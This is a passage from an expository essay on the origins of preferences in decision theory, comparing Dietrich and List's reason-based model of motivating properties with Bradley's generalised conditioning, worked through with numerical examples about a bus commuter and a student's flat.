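# Deriving preferences from the properties an agent cares about: Dietrich and List's reason-based model and Bradley's fundamental desires

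## Preferences over propositions and the question of where they come from

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they prefer some outcomes to others but are unsure what their actions will bring about. Its standard model goes back to David Hume's eighteenth-century account of action. An agent has beliefs, represented as probabilities, and preferences, represented as a ranking or as numbers. A rational agent takes the action that best satisfies her preferences, given her beliefs. Economists and philosophers have worked out the step from preferences to choice in great detail, but they have written much less about the preferences themselves, which most of them take as given. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive an agent's preferences from the properties of things that motivate her. Richard Bradley instead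 treats some desires as basic and uses the agent's beliefs to connect them to all the others.

### Alternatives, propositions and preference orders

One of the first examples that Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, discusses is a person with an appointment who can either walk or take the bus. If she walks she arrives a little late. If she takes the bus she pays for a ticket, and arrives early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. That makes four possibilities, to which Bradley's illustration attaches these numbers:

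| Alternative | What happens | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, light traffic | Early, pays for a ticket | 1 |
| Walk, light traffic | A little late, no ticket | −1 |
| Walk, heavy traffic | A little late, no ticket | −1 |
| Bus, heavy traffic | Very late, pays for a ticket | −2 |

The four rows are *alternatives*. Exactly one will come about, and each specifies everything that matters for the problem. In other applications, the alternatives might be possible worlds, bundles of goods or election candidates. A *proposition* is a set of alternatives, and it is true of the alternatives in the set. "She takes the bus" is the set containing the first and last rows, and "traffic is heavy" is the set containing the last two. The set of all four is a tautology, which is true whatever happens. Dietrich and List also model properties as sets of alternatives, so the property of arriving late is the set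 of the three alternatives in which she is late.

If propositions are sets, two descriptions that are true of the same alternatives count as one proposition, although a person might well care about one description and not the other. In this example, she pays for a ticket in exactly those alternatives in which she takes the bus, so "she pays for a ticket" and "she takes the bus" are the same proposition. Dietrich and List point out that their results still hold if one defines propositions as sentences instead, which can differ while being true of the same alternatives.

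A *preference order* ranks the alternatives. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent weakly prefers x to y, that is, wants x at least as much as y. Her preference is strict if she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. A preference order must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives she weakly prefers at least one to the other, and transitive, meaning that if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z. Completeness is a demanding requirement because a real person may have no settled view on many pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone with gaps in her ranking should be able to fill them without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

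*Utility* assigns each alternative a number, with U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only the order of these numbers matters unless there is uncertainty, in which case the distances between them matter too. Replacing the −2 in the table with −10, for example, leaves the ranking of the four alternatives unchanged but makes the bus a much worse gamble.

### Savage's acts, states and consequences

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described decision problems in terms of consequences, states and acts, as most textbooks still do. *Consequences* are whatever the agent cares about, *states* are the features of the world outside her control on which the consequences depend, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The agent assigns utilities to consequences and probabilities to states. The value of an act is its expected utility,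 which is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Suppose taking the bus leads to a consequence with utility −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking leads to one with utility −1 in either case. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and walking has −1, so she should take the bus. She should prefer the bus whenever the probability of heavy traffic is below two-thirds.

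According to Bradley, the calculation is sound only if three conditions hold. The act and the state must together determine the consequence. The states must not depend, causally or probabilistically, on which act the agent performs. And a consequence must have the same value whichever act and state lead to it.

Bradley uses health insurance to show how easily a decision problem can violate these conditions. Suppose the consequences of buying or not buying a policy are amounts of income. Poor health may make a given income worth more to someone, because she has to pay for services she could once do without, or worth less, because she can no longer enjoy the money. Either way, the third condition fails. The second also fails if people with insurance take less care of themselves. Savage's remedy was to describe consequences in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. But the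 more detailed the description of a consequence, the harder it is to find states that determine it, as the first condition requires. Each condition is manageable alone, but Bradley objects that an ordinary decision maker can seldom satisfy all of them together.

A further limit of Savage's framework matters more for the origin of preferences. An agent has preferences over acts and consequences but not over states, so the theory cannot represent the traveller as simply hoping for light traffic.

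### Jeffrey's single desirability function

Richard Jeffrey removed these restrictions in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the formal foundation. Jeffrey saw that the line between states and consequences depends on who is deciding. Flooding in low-lying areas is a state for someone buying a house and a consequence for someone making environmental policy. So he treated states, consequences and acts all as propositions, with acts being the propositions that the agent can make true at will. One probability function P and one *desirability* function V apply to all of them.

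The desirability of a proposition β is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its probability given β:

V(β) = Σ P(x | β) V(x)

The sum runs over the alternatives x in β, and β must have a probability above zero. Decision theorists often read desirability as news value, the degree to which the agent would welcome learning that β is true. On that reading a tautology should have desirability 0, since nobody learns anything from hearing that either it will rain or it won't. In Jeffrey's theory this is a convention that fixes the zero point of the scale.

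The numbers in the table do not yet respect the convention. Suppose the traveller has not made up her mind, gives the bus and walking equal probability, and takes the traffic to be independent of her choice. Each alternative then has probability ¼ and the average over all four is −0.75. Multiplying every number by 4 and adding 3 changes none of her preferences and brings the average to 0. The bus is now worth 7 in light traffic and −5 in heavy traffic, and walking is worth −1 in either. The formula gives:

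V(bus) = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1  
V(walk) = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1

She still prefers the bus, but the same formula now also assigns a desirability to the traffic. Light traffic has desirability 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3 and heavy traffic has −3, so the theory represents her hope for light traffic as well as her preference for the bus.

The formula uses probabilities conditional on the act, so an agent whose insurance makes her careless can include that effect in the calculation, and Savage's second condition is no longer necessary. The first condition is unnecessary because the agent needs only probabilities for the consequences of an act, and the third because the value of an outcome can vary with the state in which it occurs. Where states are independent of acts and values are independent of states, Jeffrey's theory gives the same answers as Savage's. Causal decision theorists still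 object to using ordinary conditional probabilities, since an act can be evidence for a state without causing it.

Because of the zero convention, an agent's desirabilities can change when her tastes do not. Suppose the traveller hears a traffic report and raises her probability for heavy traffic from 0.5 to 0.9. The average over all four alternatives drops to −2.4, so she has to add 2.4 to every value to bring it back to 0, and the desirability of heavy traffic rises from −3 to −0.6. She dislikes heavy traffic as much as before, but she already expects it, so confirmation would be only slightly bad news. In *Desire Expectation Invariance*, Bradley and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson make the general point that, in the standard version of the theory, a proposition's desirability depends on its probability. A change in desirability alone is therefore poor evidence that the agent's tastes have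 changed. The differences in value between single alternatives, which the report did not change, are a better guide.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

A choice between two lottery tickets illustrates the difference between derived and fundamental preferences. At first, the person choosing has no reason to prefer either ticket. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, suppose that the ticket in the left hand has the number 12345 and that she gives it a 0.001 per cent chance of winning. When she learns that 12345 is the winning number, her probability rises to 99.999 per cent and she strongly prefers the left ticket to the right one. She wanted a winning ticket all along. Her preference between the two tickets was *derived* from another preference together with a belief, and it changed because the belief did. In Jeffrey's formula, the weights P(x | β) changed but the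 ranking of the alternatives did not.

The traveller's preference for the bus is of the same kind. If she learns for certain that traffic is heavy, the bus is worth −5 to her and walking is worth −1, so she walks.

A *fundamental* preference rests on no other preference. Strohmaier and Messerli take this to mean both that no other preference makes it the case that the agent has this one and that she could cite no other preference to justify it. They expect the two conditions to coincide in a well-functioning mind. What is fundamental for one person may be derived for another. In their example, two believers both want to obey God and to do good, but one wants to obey God because she wants to do good and believes that God commands it, while the other wants to do good because she wants to obey God.

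Other writers use "fundamental" in a more formal sense. Dietrich and List call preferences over the alternatives fundamental and preferences over uncertain prospects derived. Bradley, as Strohmaier and Messerli describe his proposal, treats the desirabilities of single possible worlds as fundamental because the desirability of every other proposition follows from them mathematically. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that any human mind could hold a ranking of all possible worlds, so they look for coarser fundamental preferences, such as a liking for the smell of old books. They want to identify the preferences a person has without deriving them from anything, whereas the formal usage identifies values that are enough to compute the rest. A ranking could therefore be fundamental in the formal sense even if nobody actually had it in mind.

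Theorists disagree about whether anyone has fundamental preferences. The economist Ken Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it, and Bradley sees no reason to think that people generally have such preferences. Most of us want to be wealthy, but not if others would envy us enough to try to kill us, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli defend fundamental preferences with a regress argument. If every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on for ever, which a finite mind cannot manage, or loop back on itself, which would make a preference part of its own justification.

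The regress argument shows that the chain stops somewhere at any given time, but it does not refute Bradley's point, because it does not show that the stopping points are unaffected by new information. Strohmaier and Messerli agree that new information can change them. For example, an outgoing person who reads in a letter that someone she loved has died may lose her taste for company altogether, though the letter contains nothing about the merits of parties. Bradley adds that maximising expected utility does not require unconditional desires, only that an agent's preferences among actions be consistent with the value she attaches to their consequences.

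### What the formula leaves open

Jeffrey's formula derives the value of a larger proposition from the values of the alternatives it contains. For a single alternative x, the formula reduces to V(x) = V(x), because the probability of x given x is 1, so it doesn't determine V(x). Beliefs don't help determine V(x) either, because a fully specified alternative leaves nothing relevant to be uncertain about.

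Dietrich and List set out to fill this gap in *Where do preferences come from?* (drafted in 2010, published in 2013). On the standard view, they write, preferences are "fixed and exogenously given". They are fixed in that the agent never changes her ranking of fully specified outcomes and at most revises her preferences over actions when she learns something about their likely results. They are exogenous in that the theory does not explain how she came to have that ranking.

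People can usually say why they prefer one thing to another. In *Dietrich and List on reasons* (2023), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers a cup of coffee to a cup of peppermint tea. He says there will normally be a reason, perhaps the taste or a craving for caffeine, and it will normally lie in some property of the coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences similarly notes that whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

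The traveller's numbers presumably have reasons too. Taking the bus in heavy traffic is worth −5 to her because she hates being very late. Suppose she retires, stops minding about lateness and starts to mind about the fare. Both bus alternatives now rank below both walking ones, although she has learned nothing new about the traffic, the timetable or the price of a ticket. Given her new values, Jeffrey's formula yields the new desirability of every proposition, but it doesn't explain why her values changed, and it would have accommodated any other change just as easily. Some economists would deny that her tastes have changed and would look for an underlying desire that has stayed fixed, such as a desire for comfort, which she now satisfies in a different way.

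In Dietrich and List's model, an agent's ranking of alternatives follows from the properties that motivate her at the time and from a single, lasting ranking of combinations of properties. The traveller's preferences shift because the fare has begun to motivate her and lateness no longer does. Bradley chooses a partition, a division of the possibilities into mutually exclusive propositions, and takes the desirabilities of those propositions as basic. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he presents a change of preference as a matter of judgement, of making up one's mind. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008), he allows basic desires to change along with beliefs, under a rule called generalised conditioning that carries the change through to all other propositions. Dietrich and List thus try to explain why the traveller's basic desires changed, while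 Bradley works out what else must change as a result.

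## Fixed tastes and Bradley's reply, 1977 to 2022

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so that changes and differences in behaviour come from prices and incomes. The traveller who retires, stops minding about lateness and starts to mind about the fare seems to have acquired new tastes, but they would look to prices and incomes for the explanation. They read the old proverb that there is no arguing over tastes to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

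Stigler and Becker did not think anyone could prove directly that tastes are stable, but they recommended the assumption as a way of doing research. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops there and leaves the rest to psychologists, whereas one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a less obvious change in costs. Stigler and Becker asked to be judged by how useful the resulting explanations are.

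### Heroin, fashion and stable tastes

In their theory, households value "commodities", which they produce for themselves out of purchases, time and skill. They value the things they buy only as a means of producing these commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. Experience can change the shadow price while prices in the shops stay the same. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation. The shadow price of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it, with no change in how she ranks music against other things.

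Heroin works the other way. The commodity is euphoria, and each experience of it reduces the user's capacity to produce more later. Its shadow price rises, so she consumes less of it, but she also needs more heroin for the same effect. If a unit of euphoria that once took one dose now takes two, and she cuts her euphoria by only a quarter, she uses one and a half times as much heroin. Economists call demand inelastic when it responds little to price, as her demand for euphoria does here. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people usually suppose that the addiction causes the inelastic demand. They also predict that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or imprisoning its dealers, will mostly make addicts poorer and do little to reduce their consumption.

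For fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of her own efforts and a contribution from her social environment, and that contribution falls when the people around her dress better. She then has to buy new clothes to make up the loss, even though her desire for distinction hasn't grown. This would explain why fashions concentrate on goods that are visible and don't last long, and why people in rich countries are more concerned with fashion than people in poor ones. Stigler and Becker call their remarks on fashion tentative and offer no data for them.

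Stigler and Becker dismiss appeals to changing or differing tastes as "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures", because a theorist who can alter tastes at will can accommodate any behaviour. Their account of heroin addiction is better than such appeals because it yields a prediction about prices. But nobody can observe the shadow price of euphoria, and a theorist who can choose both the commodity and how experience affects its cost also has considerable freedom. Stigler and Becker also do not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

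### Three models of preference change

Bradley uses "Becker's thesis" for the view that behaviour in general can be explained as maximising expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. If an agent is uncertain about the world, the obvious way to reconcile a new preference with an old taste is to suppose that she has learned something. The complaint about ad hoc explanations then applies to beliefs too. Without independent evidence that the traveller learned anything when she retired, an economist who attributes a new belief to her is guessing as much as one who attributes a new taste to her.

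Bradley's three models differ in how much they allow to change. The most restrictive is *classical conditioning*, in which the agent learns that some proposition is true while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, his example is choosing a wine to take to a dinner party. He prefers white on the supposition that his hosts are serving fish, and red on the supposition that they are serving meat. If he phones and they say fish, he should adopt the preference for white that he already had on that supposition.

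*Jeffrey conditioning* also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and it covers evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose the line is bad and he only becomes more confident that he heard "fish". He moves probability between fish and meat, keeps his probabilities conditional on each, and works out the rest from there. If the α<sub>i</sub> are the cells of a partition, P is his old probability function and Q his new one, then:

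Q(β) = Σ P(β | α<sub>i</sub>) Q(α<sub>i</sub>)

A shift of this kind can reverse a preference. Bradley likes eating outdoors but has hay fever, so he hopes a friend will serve lunch inside. On the day, the pollen count is much lower than he expected, and now he hopes to eat outside. He enjoys outdoor meals and dislikes hay fever as much as before.

Fundamental desires stay fixed in both of these models, as Becker's thesis requires. In the third model, *generalised conditioning*, they can change too.

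### Deriving generalised conditioning

The rule uses a notion of *conditional desirability*, written V(β | α), which measures how welcome β would be on the supposition that α is in fact true. With the desirability of the tautology set at 0, Bradley defines it as:

V(β | α) = V(α and β) − V(α)

His example is the news that friends have arranged a picnic and that it will be sunny. The combined news is worth more than the sum of what each piece is worth alone, since each makes the other better. Its value equals the value of the news of sunshine plus the value that the news of the picnic has for someone who already knows it will be sunny. The definition gives the value of the picnic news to that person.

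Bradley also offers a money-pump argument, which aims to show that anyone who departs from the definition will accept trades that together are certain to lose her money. Suppose someone would pay £3 for sunshine and £4 for a picnic supposing there is sunshine, but £9 for both. A trader could sell her both for £9, then buy back the picnic for £4 and then the sunshine for £3, leaving her £2 poorer. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, because truths are hard to buy and sell and the value of money is not proportional to the amount.

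Now suppose the agent changes her mind about the cells of a partition, and let W be her new desirability function. Jeffrey's formula holds for the new values as it did for the old ones:

W(β) = Σ W(α<sub>i</sub> and β) Q(α<sub>i</sub> | β)

By the definition of conditional desirability, W(α<sub>i</sub> and β) is equal to W(α<sub>i</sub>) + W(β | α<sub>i</sub>). The only substantial assumption is *rigidity*, which means that the agent's conditional desirabilities given each cell do not change, so that W(β | α<sub>i</sub>) = V(β | α<sub>i</sub>). Substituting these into the formula gives generalised conditioning:

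W(β) = Σ [W(α<sub>i</sub>) + V(β | α<sub>i</sub>)] Q(α<sub>i</sub> | β)

The desirability of every other proposition is calculated from the agent's new probabilities and desirabilities for the cells. Under the zero convention, the new desirabilities of the cells, weighted by their new probabilities, must average 0.

Rigid desires also bring rigid beliefs with them. On the supposition that α is true, the desirabilities of β and not-β must average 0. If they are 4 and −1, the probability of β given α can only be 0.2, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0. Someone who keeps both desirabilities must therefore keep that probability as well, and her beliefs change by Jeffrey conditioning. (Bradley's proof deals separately with the case in which both are 0.)

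### A worked example

Suppose a student is waiting to hear which flat her university has found for her. It is equally likely to be in the city centre, where gardens are rare, or in the suburbs, where they are common. At first she doesn't mind where she lives but would like a garden. Then, without learning anything new about the flats, she comes to like city life. The desirability of the centre rises from 0 to 5 and that of the suburbs falls from 0 to −5.

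| The flat | Probability | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, garden | 0.1 | 4 | 9 |
| Suburbs, garden | 0.4 | 1 | −4 |
| Centre, no garden | 0.4 | −1 | 4 |
| Suburbs, no garden | 0.1 | −4 | −9 |

Four-fifths of the flats with gardens are in the suburbs, and four-fifths of those without are in the centre. Before the change:

V(garden) = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6  
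V(no garden) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.6

Since the centre and the suburbs both started at 0, the conditional desirabilities are the same as the numbers in the "before" column. Generalised conditioning adds 5 to each flat in the centre and subtracts 5 from each flat in the suburbs, so that:

W(garden) = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.4  
W(no garden) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−9) = 1.4

She now hopes to hear that there is no garden, because she has come to dread the suburbs and a garden would be a sign that she is going there. She still likes gardens as much as before, and in either location she would value a flat with a garden 5 points above one without.

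These values measure how welcome a piece of news would be to her, and they need not guide her actions. If her landlord offered to plant a garden wherever she ended up, accepting would give her no evidence about the location, so she should accept. The case is harder when an act is evidence of living in the suburbs but has no influence on where she lives. Jeffrey's theory would count that evidence against the act, but causal decision theorists would not.

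An economist who believes in stable tastes can account for the same numbers. Suppose the student has always thought the centre equally likely to be lively or dull, whichever flat she gets. A flat in the centre is worth 10 points more than the table's "before" column shows if the centre is lively, and 10 points less if it is dull. These differences cancel out on average, so the "before" column is still correct. Now she learns that the centre is lively. Each flat in the centre gains 10 points, which raises the overall average by 5. Subtracting 5 from every value to bring the average back to zero gives 9, −4, 4 and −9, as in the table.

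Her preferences among the four flats therefore cannot show whether her tastes or her beliefs changed, but other evidence might. If a new belief changed her preferences, she should have acquired it at some point, and hearing that the centre is dull after all should change them back.

### When the rule applies

Bradley proves that, given Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory and desirabilities without upper or lower bounds, an agent revises by generalised conditioning on a partition exactly when her preferences conditional on each cell stay the same. It seems reasonable that how a person evaluates something, supposing a proposition α is true, should not depend on how likely she thinks α is. Bradley accepts this, but points out that her conditional beliefs might change, and her conditional preferences with them.

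Bradley gives two examples. Someone who becomes more confident that the bus would make her late also becomes less likely to take it, so her belief about what will happen if she takes the bus affects her belief that she will take it. And if she gathers that someone else is going to take the bus, she may infer that he knows it is reliable and think him less likely to be late. Rigidity can also fail for reasons unrelated to evidence. If someone learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it, her attitudes will probably change in ways that do not follow from the information. Bradley therefore regards the various forms of conditioning as tools for what Jeffrey called "the art of judgement", and does not claim that they are always valid.

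Sometimes a different partition solves the problem. In another of Bradley's examples, a friend who may invite him to lunch serves either takeaway pizza, which Bradley likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. His wife reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time. This convinces him that it will be pizza this time, so an invitation becomes much more attractive. Rigidity fails on the partition into being invited and not being invited, because the probability of pizza given an invitation has changed. It holds if he divides being invited into invitations with pizza and invitations with lasagne.

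Dividing the cells further makes rigidity easier to satisfy but makes the rule less informative. On the finest partition, each cell is a single alternative, so nothing inside it can vary. Any change of mind then counts as generalised conditioning, and the rule reduces to Jeffrey's formula. The rule is informative when a coarse partition is enough, as in the student's case, where new values for two locations determine new values for four flats.

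Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's model with one by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which adapts a well-known theory of how to revise beliefs without losing consistency. He objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic, leaves out an important mechanism of change, and ignores relevant information in the preferences, particularly about which alternatives are similar and where the agent has no settled preference. Bradley partly acknowledges the last point. He represents an agent with gaps in her opinions by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions, one pair for each way of filling the gaps. But he works out his rules for agents without gaps, hoping that a theory for real people will follow.

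### Basic relative to a partition

The desirabilities the student assigns to the centre and the suburbs are basic in the sense that the calculation starts from them, but new information could still change them. The centre is worth 5 to her because it is worth 9 with a garden and 4 without, and she thinks a flat there is unlikely to have one. If she found out that every flat in the centre had a garden, the centre's advantage over the suburbs would grow from 10 points to 14. This supports Bradley's doubts about Binmore's intrinsic preferences, which are defined as preferences that no information could change. Bradley's doubts apply because the value of anything short of a fully specified alternative depends on what the agent expects to come with it.

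Some partitions are also less suitable than others. Suppose we treat the student's attitude to gardens as the basic one that changed. The desirability of the centre on the supposition of a garden was 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 before the change and is 9 − (−1.4) = 10.4 after it. Rigidity therefore fails, and new values for "garden" and "no garden" would not determine the rest. So a desire can be basic for one change and derived for another, depending on which partition leaves the conditional desires unchanged.

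Strohmaier and Messerli defend fundamental preferences with a regress argument about where a person's justifications end. But Bradley's cells are where a calculation starts, and a person might well have further reasons for valuing them as she does. For example, the student could prefer the centre because she wants company, and she could have no further reason for wanting company.

Strohmaier and Messerli agree with Stigler and Becker that there is such a stopping point but, unlike them, think that it moves. They mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer tax accountancy. Some such changes come from learning more about the jobs, but they think that what a person wants sometimes "just changes fundamentally". Bradley's rule can represent such a change without settling whether the desire that changed was fundamental in their sense.

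### Joyce's objection to conditional desirability

Bradley's definition implies that V(α | α) = 0. Once a person supposes that α is true, the news that α is true is worth nothing to her. The philosopher James M. Joyce finds this implausible, since people can be glad or sorry about things they already know or take for granted. He prefers to equate the desirability of β on the supposition of α with V(α and β), the desirability of α and β both being true.

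Joyce also thinks his measure is better suited to deliberation. In his example, someone is choosing between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose birdwatching is worth 8 with binoculars and 2 with a wetsuit, surfing is worth 1 with binoculars and 10 with a wetsuit, and the probability of binoculars is 0.6 whichever she chooses. Birdwatching then has an expected value of 5.6 and surfing 4.6. But on Bradley's measure, each activity is worth 0 on the supposition that she does it, which doesn't help her choose between them. According to Joyce, a deliberator has to compare her prospects on one supposition with her prospects on the other, so she needs a measure that keeps the value of what she is supposing.

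Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that she needs no such comparison. The figure of 5.6 comes from the ordinary desirabilities of two situations, birdwatching with binoculars and birdwatching with a wetsuit, and their probabilities on the supposition that she goes birdwatching. The figure for surfing comes from two other situations in the same way. She assesses all four situations from her current perspective and picks the act with the higher total. Bradley also finds it odd that Joyce combines an absolute measure of desirability with a relative measure of probability, since the probability of getting wet given rain does not reflect how likely rain is.

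He agrees, though, that one can define both measures, that both may be useful, and that people can make comparisons across suppositions. He objects only to treating those comparisons as primitive and deriving numerical desirabilities from them, because he doesn't see how anyone could make the comparisons without already having at least rough numbers. He adds that Joyce has persuaded him that causal decision theory is correct.

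The dispute matters less to generalised conditioning than one might expect. Bradley's conditional desirabilities can be written out as differences between ordinary ones, which gives:

W(β) = Σ [V(α<sub>i</sub> and β) + W(α<sub>i</sub>) − V(α<sub>i</sub>)] Q(α<sub>i</sub> | β)

Joyce could accept this formula, but he could not describe it as holding his own conditional desirabilities fixed, because V(α and β) changes when the agent's attitude to α changes. Bradley used this point against Joyce's measure in 2007. Someone who decides to get fit may come to welcome a long walk to work, and so also welcome walking to work while talking to her mother on the phone. Bradley's measure, unlike Joyce's, reflects the fact that her attitude to the phone call, supposing that she walks, has not changed.

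### Why desirability varies with probability

When only beliefs about a partition change, and the probabilities within each cell stay the same, Bradley holds that the differences in desirability between the cells should stay the same too. For a partition into α and not-α, the zero convention then leaves only one possible value:

W(α) = [1 − Q(α)] × [V(α) − V(not-α)]

This is why heavy traffic became less unwelcome news to the traveller after the traffic report, and its desirability would reach 0 if she were certain of it. The desirability of good news likewise falls towards 0 as the agent comes to expect it.

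This creates an apparent paradox, which Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey. Suppose someone judges an act desirable, decides to perform it and is certain that she will. The act is then worth no more to her than a tautology, so she seems to have no reason to go through with it. Bradley answers that the low value is a result of her decision and cannot be a reason against it. As she becomes more confident that she will act, the desirability of acting falls towards 0, but the desirability of not acting falls by the same amount, so her preference between them is as strong as before. Once she is certain, she no longer has an open alternative to compare the act with.

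David Lewis overlooked this dependence on probability in his well-known argument against the *desire-as-belief* thesis, which holds that a rational person desires a proposition exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If the thesis were true, desires would follow from beliefs about value. Lewis assumed *Invariance*, the principle that learning that a proposition α is true does not change its desirability. Together, the thesis and Invariance imply that learning α never changes the agent's probability that α is good, so α and the proposition that α is good must be probabilistically independent.

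But learning can destroy independence. Suppose "α" and "α is good" are independent and each has probability one half, so the four possible combinations are equally likely. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, each with probability one third. The probability that α is good is now two thirds, but given α it is still one half. Lewis concluded that a rational agent cannot conform to the thesis.

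In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Stefánsson and Bradley reply that Invariance is at fault, because it is inconsistent with the standard version of the decision theory Lewis was using. In that version, V(α) has to approach the desirability of the tautology as the probability of α approaches 1, and the tautology's desirability is the same whatever the agent learns. Rejecting Invariance does not rescue the simplest form of desire-as-belief, since they have a separate counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness. Versions with more levels are consistent with Jeffrey's theory, but only if the content of a claim such as "α is good" is not fixed. An agent who conforms to one of these versions may therefore change her desires without simply becoming more or less confident of a fixed claim about value.

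None of this explains why the student came to like the city, because generalised conditioning takes the new value of the centre as given. In his 2022 replies, Bradley agrees with the philosopher Johanna Thoma that preferences for properties often explain preferences for fully described outcomes. For example, he wants a particular pear because he likes sweet fruit and believes that this pear is sweet. He thinks a proposition can capture such a property, so his own theory already has what it needs to explain preferences this way. But liking sweet fruit doesn't commit him to wanting every sweet pear. If this one is also discoloured, and he dislikes discoloured fruit, whether he wants it depends on his attitude to fruit that is both sweet and discoloured.

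## Dietrich and List's model of motivating properties, 2009 to 2013

Dietrich and List start from a ranking of whole combinations of properties, rather than a list of the properties someone likes. As the discoloured pear illustrates, such a list isn't enough to work out her preferences. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2011), drafted in 2009, described alternatives by their positions on several dimensions, such as how left-wing or how religious a policy platform is. Their two 2013 papers replaced these dimensions with properties that an alternative either has or lacks.

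### The parts of the model

The set X contains the alternatives, and the set P contains the *possible reasons*, which are all the properties that could motivate the agent. Her *motivational state*, M, is the set of properties that motivate her at a given time. For each motivational state she could be in, the agent has a preference order, written ≽<sub>M</sub>. Only one of these orders describes her preferences at any moment, and she need not be aware of the others. They represent what she would prefer if different properties motivated her.

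Before the traveller in the bus example retires, M contains the properties of being a little late and being very late. After she retires, M contains only the property of paying a fare. In the model, she has both preference orders all along, in the sense that she is disposed to adopt each in the matching state.

A motivational state can contain properties that no single alternative has all of. One motivating property may be true only of x and another only of y, so the agent has to weigh them against each other. It may also be psychologically impossible for some sets of possible reasons to motivate an agent together, because one motive can crowd out another. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who focus on a financial reward can lose sight of the good they would do.

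The idea that preferences depend on properties is older than Dietrich and List's model. They credit the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 traced consumers' preferences among goods to their characteristics, and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, held that a person's attitudes to the properties of an outcome fully explain her attitude to the outcome, and he called this a "platitude of desiderative structure". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, assumes only that attitudes to properties partly explain attitudes to outcomes. Dietrich and List extend Pettit's idea by letting the set of motivating properties change, and they work out what has to stay the same when it does.

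### How a property comes to motivate someone

Dietrich and List describe three accounts of when a property motivates an agent and do not choose between them. On the simplest account, a property motivates her as soon as she has the concept of it, so that she distinguishes alternatives that have it from those that lack it. If she draws no distinction between worlds with an even number of grains of sand and worlds with an odd number, this difference cannot affect her choices. Dietrich and List think having the concept is probably necessary but may not be enough.

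On the second account, the agent must also understand the property qualitatively. A policy maker may know that one foreign policy would lead to war and another would not, but have so little sense of what war involves that the difference doesn't motivate her. Hearing someone describe living through a war might change that, even if she learned nothing new about the likely effects of either policy.

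The third account appeals to attention, because people cannot attend to everything they understand. On this account, a property motivates an agent only if she focuses on it or uses it as a criterion. This leaves her some control, because she can ask which considerations ought to count and then concentrate on those.

The three accounts differ on whether the prospect of war motivates the policy maker. It already does on the first account, it does not on the second, and on the third it depends on what she is thinking about. Dietrich and List's axioms connect motivating properties to preferences, so they lead to different predictions about her on different accounts.

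### The two axioms

Let M<sub>x</sub> stand for the motivating properties that are true of the alternative x, and let ~<sub>M</sub> stand for indifference in the state M.

*Axiom 1.* If M<sub>x</sub> = M<sub>y</sub>, then x ~<sub>M</sub> y.

Under this axiom, the agent is indifferent between two alternatives if they have the same motivating properties. On the first and third accounts this is true almost by definition, since an agent who lacks the concept of a property, or ignores it, cannot base a preference on it. On the second account it is a psychological hypothesis. It implies that a policy maker with no real understanding of war is indifferent between two policies that differ only in whether they lead to war. If she still prefers the policy that avoids war, perhaps because everyone has told her that wars are terrible, either the axiom or the account is wrong.

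*Axiom 2.* Suppose M′ contains every property in M and some others, and none of the others is true of x or y. Then x ≽<sub>M</sub> y if and only if x ≽<sub>M′</sub> y.

For example, if a man starts to care whether there is Bordeaux at dinner, his preference between two dinners without wine should stay the same.

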